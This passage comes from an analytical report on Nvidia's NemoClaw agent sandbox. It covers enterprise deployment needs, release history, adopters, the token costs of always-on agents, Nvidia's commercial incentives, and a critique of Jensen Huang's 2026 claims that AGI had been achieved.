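| Keeping employees apart | A sandbox for each agent | 200 virtual machines, or a platform that separates users |
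| Logging in | Device pairing for each dashboard | Remote access tied to company accounts, and a checklist for when someone leaves |
| Installing and updating | Unattended installation and a rebuild command | Scripts that run on every machine, and a test group for new versions |
| Setting access rules | Reusable rule files | A way to send out changes and confirm that every machine has them |
| Keeping records | Session logs in each sandbox | Automatic collection, central storage and alerts |
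| Controlling costs | No spending cap | A separate account key and limit for each employee |
| Recovering from failures | A backup during each rebuild | Independent backups, monitoring and someone on call |

None of this is unusual, and a firm with an experienced infrastructure team may already have half of it. A firm without one would still have a substantial project ahead after running NemoClaw's single installation command. Either firm would do better to start with about ten volunteers whose agents have no access to customer data. The trial would show how often the agents request access to new sites and how much they cost to run, the two numbers the firm most needs before deciding about the other 190 people.

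### Releases since March

NemoClaw supported Hermes as well as OpenClaw by 26 May, when NVIDIA fixed Hermes's startup in version 0.0.52. On 8 July, LangChain (2026) announced a NemoClaw blueprint for its Deep Agents harness. *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists all three.

NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.112 by 20 August and version 0.0.135 on 15 October, an average of roughly one release every day and a half since March. Releases slowed in the autumn, but there were still five between 6 and 15 October. Most of the changes Nvidia lists for those ten days are repairs and extra checks. For example, if a backup fails while NemoClaw is replacing an OpenClaw sandbox, the original sandbox now stays in place and usable.

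The repairs are welcome, but frequent changes make more work for a company that has written its own scripts around NemoClaw. On 6 October, Nvidia retired the commands for saving selected parts of a sandbox. A company that had based its backups on those commands would have had to redo its backup scripts. It could avoid such changes by staying on an old version, but it would miss the security fixes.

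In its support list, Nvidia still gives NemoClaw's stage as "alpha" and its label as "Early preview", as it has since March. The same list shows what Nvidia has tested:

| | Tested | Tested with limitations | Experimental or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnesses | OpenClaw, Hermes, Deep Agents Code | None | None |
| Computers | Linux with Docker, Nvidia's DGX Spark | Macs with Apple chips, Windows, Nvidia's DGX Station | RTX graphics cards on Linux |
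| Chat apps | Slack, Discord, Telegram | WhatsApp, WeChat | Microsoft Teams, Google Chat |
| Models | Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter services | Local models through Ollama or vLLM | Local models through llama.cpp or Nvidia's own NIM |

"Tested" means that a feature has passed Nvidia's checks, but it may not have been through months of heavy use. Nvidia tests Hermes, for instance, but doesn't yet claim that it is as ready for production as OpenClaw. Nvidia has validated installation on Ubuntu 24.04, but says only that Rocky and Alma "may work". Both are free equivalents of Red Hat's Linux, which many companies use on their servers.

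Support may be a bigger obstacle than any missing feature. Nvidia's maintainers respond to problems on a "best-effort basis", with no guaranteed response time. If all 200 agents stopped working, the firm would have no promise of help that day or even that week.

### Who is using it?

In its June press release, NVIDIA named 11 engineering-software companies as among the first to build "autonomous AI engineers" with NemoClaw. It also described a pilot at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. The details vary a lot from company to company:

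| Company | What NVIDIA reported in June | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Uses OpenShell to secure ChipStack, an agent that designs and checks chips | In use, with Nvidia as the first customer for autonomous checking |
| Dassault Systèmes | Is turning its 3DEXPERIENCE agent platform into a product with NemoClaw and OpenShell | Product development |
| Siemens | Is adding NemoClaw and OpenShell to its Fuse agent for electronics design | Integration |
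| Synopsys | Is working with Nvidia on always-on agents for chip design | Development |
| Foxconn | Is trying NemoClaw in two healthcare products and building a factory agent | Pilot and development |

According to NVIDIA, such agents can cut weeks of engineering work to hours. It doesn't say which tasks it timed, how many runs it measured, or how often engineers had to correct the results. It also warns in the legal notice at the end of the release that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages". The claim is plausible for chip checking, where much of the work is running a test, reading the errors and trying again. But so far it is only a claim by a company that supplies the software and, in Cadence's case, also buys the finished product.

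These companies also have different needs from the firm with 200 employees. They are building agents into their own products and have plenty of engineers to supply the missing controls. Their interest is a good sign for NemoClaw as a set of parts, but it is little evidence of how well NemoClaw would work as an office assistant.

The figures published with LangChain's blueprint describe the model and harness rather than the sandbox. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents* that, according to the two companies, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra matched the highest-scoring closed model on business tasks at a tenth of the cost per run of leading closed models. LangChain achieved this by adjusting its harness after studying how the model behaved on LangChain's own public benchmark. Because the same benchmark was used to score the system, a company should expect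 a smaller benefit on its own work until it has tried the system there.

By the end of the year, the adopters Nvidia announced were mostly using OpenShell rather than NemoClaw. On 1 December, Nvidia listed CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among OpenShell's adopters. Adoption can mean that the work is still in progress. In October, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had only started connecting one of its security products to OpenShell and also planned a link to Sentry, an Nvidia product not due until early 2027.

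The broadest figure comes from Nvidia's Barkley (2026), who wrote in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations had used OpenShell. He didn't say how many were running it in their daily business. His article announced that Nvidia was giving OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that hosts Kubernetes. CNCF (2026) accepted it at the entry level, which is for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production". New projects often start at that level, but it suggests that many of those hundreds of organisations may only have been trying OpenShell out.

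Nobody outside Nvidia and its partners seems to have published a detailed account of running NemoClaw across a company. The closest accounts concern OpenClaw and come from organisations with a stake in it. Red Hat (2026) deployed OpenClaw to demonstrate its own AI platform. In Lin's announcement of OpenClaw's business version, OpenAI engineer RJ Marsan said an internal agent called Androidclaw could trace a fault, write a fix and add it to the company's code with video evidence. The example is impressive, but it doesn't show how often Androidclaw gets things wrong or how many people look after it.

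### Other ways to manage company agents

NemoClaw's most direct rival for the 200-employee firm is OpenClaw Enterprise, which the OpenClaw Foundation announced on 29 September. It provides the control plane that NemoClaw lacks, with separation between tenants and records of each agent's full lifecycle. OpenAI started the project and gave it to the foundation, which has since developed it with Red Hat and Nvidia. Nvidia is therefore helping to build a rival to its own software, although the two could work together because a company can swap in a different sandbox. OpenClaw Enterprise is also young. Lin recommended it for internal pilots and expected version 1.0 by the end of the year.

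Ordinary OpenClaw has also become more suitable for teams. Version 2.0 added role-based permissions, approvals, auditing and gateways that several people can share. Franzen judged that it increasingly had the security and isolation features its critics wanted, "but not necessarily by default". A company would have to turn them on and keep them on. Because some of these controls run inside OpenClaw, they work better alongside a sandbox than in place of one.

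A company that already uses Kubernetes has more options. Red Hat's Developer Sandbox, a service for trying out software, gives each user a separate OpenClaw assistant about a minute after they enter a model key. Red Hat also supports OpenShell on its commercial AI platform. Cloud Native Now's *Solo.io Extends kagent Runtime to NemoClaw Governance Framework for AI Agents* describes how IT teams can run NemoClaw through kagent, a tool for deploying agents across a group of servers.

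Nvidia and Google are also connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that suspends idle agents and frees their computing power for others. Suspending agents could greatly reduce the hardware needed for 200 assistants that are idle most of the day, though each one would still have to resume for its heartbeat.

NemoClaw is a reasonable choice for an individual or a small team on one machine, and it is free to try. A firm that wants agents for all its employees should probably start with OpenClaw Enterprise or a Kubernetes platform and run OpenShell underneath. Otherwise it would spend months building a control plane that others already offer for free.

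## What does Nvidia gain if always-on agents spread?

Nvidia charges nothing for NemoClaw, but nearly all of its revenue comes from the computers that run AI models, and always-on agents add to those computers' workload. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, about 93%. If agents spread, most of Nvidia's gain will probably come from data centres too, whether or not the agents run in NemoClaw.

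### How many tokens an always-on agent uses

A person who has ten 2,000-token exchanges with a chatbot each day uses 20,000 tokens. A claw that wakes every 30 minutes and reads 20,000 tokens each time uses 960,000 a day, or 48 times as many, even if nobody gives it any work.

The 30-minute interval is realistic. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* lists it as the default, or an hour for people who connect Claude through an account login instead of an API key. The 20,000-token figure could be far too low or too high. By default, each heartbeat sends the model the whole conversation so far, which OpenClaw puts at about 100,000 tokens. Setting each heartbeat to start a fresh session cuts this to between 2,000 and 5,000.

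| Assumption | Tokens per wake | Tokens per day | Multiple of the chat user's 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 20,000 | 960,000 | 48 |
| OpenClaw, full history | 100,000 | 4.8 million | 240 |
| OpenClaw, fresh session | 2,000–5,000 | 96,000–240,000 | 5–12 |
| Average OpenClaw request on OpenRouter | 58,000 | 2.8 million | 140 |

The last row comes from an OpenRouter snapshot of 24 August, which shows 139.8 billion tokens over 2.4 million requests. OpenRouter labels the total as 30 days of traffic, but it looks more like one day's, given the site's other figures. The average per request should hold either way. However, that average covers every kind of request, and a heartbeat that triggers a task will need several requests.

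The fresh-session figure may be too low. *MacAgentBench* (2026) recorded an OpenClaw system prompt of more than 33,000 characters. OpenClaw sends these standing instructions with each request, and at about four characters per token, they take up roughly 8,000 tokens before the agent reads anything else. However, OpenClaw skips some heartbeats, for example when the agent is busy or its checklist is blank.

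Heartbeats may not be the main expense. In *I reduced my OpenClaw token usage by 10x*, one user reports cutting back heartbeats, then finding that four daily scheduled jobs and a handful of group-chat replies each used more tokens than the heartbeats did. Calls averaged about 160,000 tokens because the agent had never summarised conversations that had run for days or weeks. Long answers make this worse. In an example from UT Austin, an 8,000-token answer adds 64,000 input tokens over the next eight turns because the model processes it again each turn.

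*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a coding chat, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task. Nvidia's claim that always-on agents need 1,000 times the computation of earlier reasoning models is therefore at least plausible for programming, though a claw that mostly checks a calendar does a different kind of work.

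The harness also affects how many tokens an agent uses. *SCLATE* (2026) found that Hermes used between 2.6 and 6.4 times as many tokens as Claude Code with the same model, largely because it called the model more often. An inefficient harness raises users' costs and brings more business to chip suppliers.

### Why 48 times the tokens isn't 48 times the revenue

An agent keeps sending the model text that the model has already processed. Model providers can cache this text, which means saving the results of processing it and reusing them. In UT Austin's example, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input rate. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed.

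If 95,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a full-history heartbeat were cached, the heartbeat would cost the same as 14,500 ordinary tokens. The claw's bill would be about 35 times the chat user's, instead of 240 times. But providers keep cached text for a limited time, so it may expire before the next heartbeat and the saving would be lost.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Steinberger's three-person team used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a cost of $1.3 million, which OpenAI paid. About 100 Codex coding agents used the tokens to work on OpenClaw's code. The total is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it implies an average price of about $2.16 per million tokens. At that price, the 2.8 million tokens in the table would cost about $6 a day.

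Many people would object to paying $180 a month for an assistant that mostly reports nothing new. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users complained about paying for work they had never asked for and couldn't see, but seldom about the price itself. One user couldn't keep messages below 100,000 tokens even when typing only "test". Sam Altman has also called the cost of tokens a "huge issue", according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Token use can't keep multiplying unless the price falls or people think the results are worth the money.

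Nvidia also doesn't receive all of that money. The user pays a model provider, which pays for data centres that may not contain Nvidia chips. Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Chinese models, which dominate OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter, may run in China, where Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no data-centre computing sales.

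### Huang's token factories

Huang openly connects agents to Nvidia's business. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compares older computers to warehouses because they stored files that people had already made. He calls AI data centres factories because they generate new tokens each time, which their owners sell.

Huang says tokens are starting to come in tiers, like iPhones, from free to premium with several kinds in between. A few minutes later he says "the iPhone of tokens arrived". When Fridman asks whether he means OpenClaw, he says yes, then broadens his answer to "agents in general", then names OpenClaw again. He seems to mean that agents will make ordinary people want tokens in large quantities, much as the iPhone made them want mobile data. Nvidia would benefit just as much if people used Hermes or Claude instead of OpenClaw, as long as enough of the tokens came from Nvidia's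 chips.

Huang also proposes an "agentic scaling law". AI developers had already found that models improve with more training and with more time spent on each question. Agents can use still more computing power by starting helper agents, which he compares to growing Nvidia by hiring employees. The agents' experiences then become training data for better models, so he concludes that intelligence will scale with computing power alone.

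"Law" is too strong a word for this, because Huang gives no formula or measurements to show how much the work improves as the number of agents rises. *SCLATE* found that models using more tokens were not consistently more accurate. One model came within 4.1 percentage points of the accuracy of the model that used the most tokens, with about a third as many, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 while using fewer tokens. More agents may well get more done, but some of the extra tokens are wasted, and Nvidia's customers have to pay for those too.

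His forecasts are even bolder:

- **Token prices.** Huang says somebody will soon pay $1,000 per million tokens, adding, "It's not if, it's only when." That is about 460 times the average on Steinberger's bill. He means specialised work, where it might make sense: a million tokens that solved a drug company's problem would be cheap at $1,000. The illustrative claw would cost $960 a day at that price, so nobody would use such tokens for heartbeats.
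- **Token costs.** He also says the cost of producing tokens falls tenfold every year. Both forecasts could be right, since cheap tokens can get cheaper while a new top tier appears. But if the average price also fell tenfold, people would have to use more than ten times as many tokens for total spending to grow.
- **Nvidia's revenue.** Asked whether Nvidia could be worth $10 trillion, Huang says it could have $3 trillion in revenue "in the near future". Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the current quarter as about $130 billion. Four such quarters would make $520 billion, so revenue would have to grow almost sixfold. If it kept doubling every year, that would take about two and a half years.

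Huang sees no physical limit to this except energy, and he is sure the world will find enough of it. He spends less time on what seems the harder question, whether the buyers of tokens will earn enough from them to keep paying. Nvidia's customers would need those payments to recover those trillions.

Huang told Stratechery that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which perhaps $15 billion to $17 billion goes on land, power and the building. Most of the rest goes on computing, networking and storage, which are Nvidia's business. Agents give Nvidia a second kind of chip to sell. Searching a database or opening a spreadsheet usually runs on a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in any computer, while the expensive AI chip sits idle. Nvidia now sells its own CPU, Vera, designed to keep that idle time short.

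### Desktop machines and Nemotron models

Nvidia can also profit when people stop renting computing power and run agents at home or in the office. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) promotes RTX Spark laptops and two desktop machines, DGX Spark and the larger DGX Station. Since 1 December, Nvidia's set-up app has been able to link up to eight DGX Sparks, which pool their memory to run very large open models. Delgado says this keeps data local and eliminates "per-token fees".

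The second benefit depends heavily on which model the machine replaces. Ignoring electricity, a $5,000 machine that took over the $6-a-day claw would pay for itself in a little over two years. If the claw had been using hosted Nemotron 3 Super, at $0.10 per million input tokens, the machine would save about 28 cents a day and take nearly 50 years to pay for itself. For a single agent, privacy is usually a better reason to buy a machine.

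Desktop machines are also a small business compared with data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $8.2 billion for Edge Computing, the only segment outside data centres. That is 7% of revenue, and DGX machines surely account for only part of it.

Nemotron models are free to download, so they mostly help Nvidia indirectly. Huang told Fridman that building them teaches Nvidia what future chips will need to do. He also wants every industry and country to be able to use AI, which he thinks is impossible if all the good models are proprietary. That is a reasonable public argument, and wider use of AI would also give Nvidia more customers.

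On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027. The company promises that it will generate tokens up to five times faster, with accuracy close to that of the best models. According to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, a Chinese report on the launch, Nvidia will follow Super with Ultra for harder tasks and Lightning for cheap, routine ones. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, is due in mid-December. It makes quick choices, such as which tool to use or whether to pass a request to a larger model or a person.

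Nvidia also runs Nemotron on its own hosted service, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models. But Nemotron has not been popular with OpenClaw users so far, judging by its tiny share of their traffic on OpenRouter.

### Does NemoClaw tie people to Nvidia?

Not very tightly. NemoClaw needs neither an Nvidia chip nor an Nvidia model, so what Nvidia earns depends on the operator's choices:

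| Set-up | Where the model runs | What Nvidia earns |
|---|---|---|
| A Mac with a small local model | On the Mac | Nothing |
| A Mac with Claude | In data centres that Anthropic uses | Something, if those contain Nvidia chips |
| A Linux server with Nvidia's hosted Nemotron | On Nvidia's service | Any usage fees, and a possible future customer |
| A DGX Spark with a local Nemotron model | On the DGX Spark | The price of the machine, once |

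The defaults do favour Nvidia, but operators can change them.

Nvidia has profited from free software before, on stricter terms. Its CUDA software lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other kinds of computing. Huang told Fridman that adding CUDA to gaming chips raised their cost by 50% and wiped out the company's gross profit. Nvidia's market value fell from roughly $7 billion to $1.5 billion, and he says the decision took a decade to pay off. It paid off because millions of developers wrote CUDA programs, which need Nvidia chips. He now says Nvidia's most important advantage is the number of machines that run CUDA.

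Unlike CUDA, NemoClaw doesn't lock users in to Nvidia's chips, so it gives Nvidia less of a competitive advantage but is fairer to users. Nvidia has also given OpenShell to an independent foundation, which makes it harder to add a lock later. Nvidia seems to be trying to remove a reason for not using agents, trusting that enough of the resulting work will run on its chips.

### Could cheaper and local models shrink the market?

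If Nemotron 4 Super really produces tokens five times faster on the same chip, the same work will need a fifth of the chips. Nemotron 3.5 Decision would save more by keeping simple choices away from large models. Heartbeats are among the easiest work to move out of data centres. OpenClaw suggests saving money by running them on a model with about a billion parameters, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

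In *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, Martindale (2026) connects Nvidia's enthusiasm for local models with falling rental prices for AI chips in Asia. He links the fall to a US crackdown on smuggling chips into China, so it may not reflect lower worldwide demand. Still, demand for rented chips can weaken.

The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper tokens could similarly make so many new uses worthwhile that total spending rises. OpenRouter's growth offers some support for this. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that Chinese open models, which are generally cheap, went from about 2% of use in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later, and have driven a near-tripling of token volume since March. OpenRouter's revenue, mainly a cut of what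 customers spend, also grew by about 29% a month, though some of those customers may have moved from other services.

Running agents on desktop machines could also require more chips for the same number of tokens. A data-centre chip can serve many people in turn, while a desktop chip sits idle whenever its owner's agent has nothing to do. Nvidia would benefit from this only if people bought its machines instead of Apple's.

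So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year when models became much cheaper to run. But Nvidia doesn't report how much of this came from agents, let alone always-on ones. Large companies also order chips based on what they expect to need, so if they have overestimated, Nvidia's revenue could fall even while the use of agents keeps rising.

### How much should this count against Huang's claims?

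Huang gains if people believe that agents are important, and he openly says that persuasion is part of his job. He told Fridman that he uses his GTC keynotes for "shaping the belief system of my partners in the industry". Some of those partners must spend billions on factories before Nvidia can sell its next product. Speeches meant to get them to invest are a poor source of balanced forecasts.

Still, profiting from a claim doesn't make it false. By his account, Huang persuaded several memory makers about three years ago to invest in high-bandwidth memory, which few computers then used. He stood to gain from that too, and he was right. The memory became standard in AI data centres, and the companies had record years. But Huang chose this example himself, so it may not be representative of his forecasts.

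Huang also has information that outsiders lack, because Nvidia works with nearly every AI company and sees their orders early. Nvidia is risking its own money too, with supply commitments that rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. That is good evidence that he is sincere about the demand for AI computing, but much weaker evidence that he is sincere about OpenClaw, since Nvidia could sell the same chips for any other agent.

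It makes sense to give Huang's word little weight where he offers no figures, and to check his other claims against sources that don't depend on Nvidia. Such sources clearly support his claim that agents use far more tokens than chatbots. His forecasts of $1,000 tokens and $3 trillion in revenue can't be checked yet, and Nvidia has the most to gain from them.

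## What did Huang claim when he said AGI had been achieved?

Huang claimed that an AI agent might already be able to create a company worth a billion dollars, even if the company soon closed. He was answering Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI roughly that way for his question. Most researchers use the term more broadly, to mean an AI that can match people across the full range of mental abilities. The evidence in March was clearly against AI having reached that level. AI has since made major advances, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, but most common definitions of AGI depend on abilities that a proof doesn't test.

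### The exchange with Fridman

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Huang and Fridman discuss AGI for a little over three minutes, just before the two-hour mark. The podcast's transcript has "Claude" and "Open-Claude" where they probably said "claw" and "OpenClaw", so a reader could easily think they were discussing Anthropic's model.

Fridman agrees with Huang that any timeline for AGI depends on the definition. He then offers a definition that he admits is perhaps "ridiculous", an AI system that can "essentially do your job". He specifies that the system would have to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang asks whether the company has to be a good one. Fridman answers that it has to be worth more than a billion dollars, and that the work includes innovating, finding customers, selling to them, and managing a team of agents and humans. He asks whether this is five, 10, 15 or 20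 years away.

"I think it's now," Huang says. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Fridman asks whether an AI system could run a company. Huang says it is possible, and points out, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagines a claw creating a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents, after which the business closes. The internet boom produced plenty of companies like that, he says, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could produce today. He says he doesn't know what the app would be, but he couldn't have predicted the boom's successes either.

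Fridman warns that people will get excited about launching an agent and making a lot of money, and Huang replies that this is already happening. He says people in China are having their claws look for work and try to earn money. He wouldn't be surprised if one of them had a sudden hit with a cute digital influencer or an app for feeding a virtual pet that people might use for a couple of months and then forget. But he adds that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent."

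### Would the app be worth a billion dollars?

If two billion people pay 50 cents each, the app takes in $1 billion. Huang said "a few billion" people, and three billion would bring in $1.5 billion. Three billion people is more than a third of everyone alive and nearly four times the number of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in October 2025.

But this is revenue, and Fridman asked about the company's value. App stores often keep up to 30% of each payment, which would leave $1.05 billion before tax and running costs. If everyone knows the business is about to close, it is worth roughly the money it has left. So even with one of the largest audiences in history, Huang's company might not pass Fridman's test.

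A company can be worth a billion dollars with far less revenue. Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue. This helps Huang, because it shows that a tiny team with a simple app can pass Fridman's test. But Facebook paid that much because it expected Instagram's users to stay. A company's value nearly always depends on how long people expect it to last, so Huang's "you didn't say forever" changes the test more than it might seem to. Investors can also overvalue a doomed company, as many did during the internet boom, but then the high price is evidence of their mistake rather than of the AI's ability.

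Huang's version also removes most of the work on Fridman's list. In his example, the agent starts a business, public enthusiasm makes it grow, and the business closes before there is much to run. That wouldn't show that the agent can run a company. Webvan, an online grocer, was worth billions of dollars after going public in 1999 and went bankrupt in 2001. An agent today could probably build a website as good as Webvan's, but Webvan also had to raise money, build warehouses, hire drivers and deliver fresh food on time, and those were the parts that ruined it.

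### From "not out of the question" to "achieved"

Huang described his imaginary app as "not out of the question". The possibility of one such success, which could come from luck, does not show that AI has achieved general intelligence.

Fridman asked what an AI system is able to do and didn't require that one had already built such a company, so the lack of an example in March doesn't prove Huang wrong. But being able to do something means being able to do it reasonably often, whereas something that is merely possible might happen only by luck.

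With enough agents, luck becomes likely. Suppose that each agent's app has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an enormous hit, and that a million people set their agents to work. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The newspapers could then truthfully report that an AI had built a billion-dollar business, even though any particular agent would almost certainly fail. Huang's comment that nobody could have predicted the winners of the internet boom fits this picture rather well.

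A defender of Huang could fairly reply that most human founders fail too, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of general intelligence. A better test would be whether agents succeed about as often as capable founders with the same money and time. Huang mentioned people in China who were trying to earn money with their agents, but he gave no success rate. His argument supports only the claim that an agent might get lucky, which is much weaker than "we've achieved AGI".

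### Was "zero percent" a retreat?

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, treats Huang's remark that 100,000 agents have no chance of building Nvidia as a sign that he knew AI still fell short of human abilities. A good argument for this reading is that Fridman's first version of the test was doing Huang's job, which is running Nvidia. If 100,000 agents can't build the company, one agent presumably can't run it. On that version of the test, Huang took back his claim about two minutes after making it.

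The other reading is that he was only clarifying how limited his claim was. By the time he answered, Fridman had changed the test from "do your job" to building a company worth more than a billion dollars. Nvidia was worth over $4 trillion, more than 4,000 times as much. The zero odds are also little evidence of whether AI has reached human level, since 100,000 randomly chosen adults with laptops would also have a close to zero chance of building Nvidia.

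The second reading fits the conversation better, because Huang had already limited his claim to a short-lived hit before he mentioned Nvidia. But if he meant only that an agent might have a brief commercial success, "AGI" was a very misleading name for it.

His other remarks also count against the "do your job" version. In the Milken Institute conversation in May, he joked that his own tasks are all typing and talking, and that AI is already superhuman at both. But he said he was working harder than ever, because a job's purpose is different from its tasks. If he is right, an AI could perform all of a chief executive's tasks and still be unable to do the job.

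### His earlier definition and five-year forecast

Huang had his own definition of AGI before he borrowed Fridman's. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2023, according to Business Insider, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AGI would arrive within ten years, and Huang said yes, depending on the definition. Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* reports that he defined AGI as software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human". He expected this within five years, which would mean by late 2028. Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* quotes him as saying of AI at the time, "We can't reason yet."

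Huang set a higher standard for AGI in a talk at Stanford in March 2024. Nellis (2024), in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, reported his guess that in five years AI would do well on "every single test that you can possibly imagine". AI could already pass bar exams, but it struggled with specialised medical exams such as gastroenterology. Huang added that AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists disagree about how the mind works and engineers need a defined goal. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted the talk, quotes him as saying "you need to know what the definition of success is".

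The 2023 forecast has turned out well. "A whole bunch of tests" leaves the choice of tests open, but by March 2026, more than two years ahead of his deadline, AI was competitive with ordinary people on most written exams. The 2024 version is much harder to meet, because a single test that people pass and AI fails would make it false. Such tests still exist, but the deadline for that forecast is March 2029.

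Huang's claim to Fridman would have been easier to defend if he had used his own definition from 2023. He could have said that AI now does well on the tests he had in mind then, which would have been both true and impressive. Instead he accepted a test that involves customers, staff and money, and he had only a hypothetical example of AI passing it.

### What he said later in 2026

| Date | What Huang said | What he was talking about | His definition |
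|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Agents such as OpenClaw | Fridman's billion-dollar company, which didn't have to last |
| 26 August | AGI achieved "for many tasks" | AI agents in general | None |
| 6 September | "AGI has arrived" | OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra | None |

Huang made the August remark on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), after Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for Nvidia's products. Huang said agents already improve themselves in a loose way, because they review each job and update their instruction file for the next one. He said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". What mattered to him was that AI was doing useful work and that companies could sell its tokens at a profit.

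This claim is much narrower than the one in March, and it is true as a statement about particular tasks. But AGI "for many tasks" is an odd idea, because the word "general" distinguishes AGI from programs that are good only at particular things, such as the chess computers that have beaten the best human players for decades.

Eleven days later Huang dropped the qualification in a post on X congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, had built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang said OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Revell (2026) covered the post for Fox Business two days later in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares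 'AGI has arrived'*.

If AGI arrived in September with a new model, it is hard to see how the industry had achieved it in March with older ones. Huang may have had two definitions in mind, but he hasn't explained them. TechSpot (2026) counted the September post as his second declaration of the year, while Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted it as his third, presumably by including the earnings call. Huang doesn't appear to have withdrawn the claim since.

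OpenAI was more careful about its own model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI, but left them to decide for themselves. The company's launch posts listed test results and didn't use the term "AGI". On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. His argument doesn't contradict Huang's claim, since a model could be both an AGI and dangerous.

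### Definitions based on human abilities

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper that few people read. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel and others. They wanted to distinguish their goal from the programs of the time, each of which could do only one thing. The book described AGI as a system with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that could solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. That definition didn't use human ability as the standard, and Kahn points out how vague "reasonable" is.

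Recent definitions of AGI compare AI with people. The most detailed one that includes scores is from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides intelligence into ten areas based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. It adapts human tests for each area and gives each one 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

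| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories is the most revealing result. The tests in this area include remembering the gist of a story, keeping to somebody's preferences over time and learning a procedure well enough to repeat it later. Most people do these things every day at work. An AI with full marks in the other nine areas and zero in this one would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though the AI would remember nothing from one day to the next.

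An agent such as OpenClaw might do better than a model alone, because it saves notes in text files and reads them later. Whether this should count is a matter of judgement, since the notes help make up for the model's poor memory but don't improve the memory itself.

Weighting the areas equally is also a judgement. Reaction speed and similar skills count for as much as reasoning, and a different weighting would change the total. But it wouldn't change whether an AI reaches 100%, because that requires full marks in every area.

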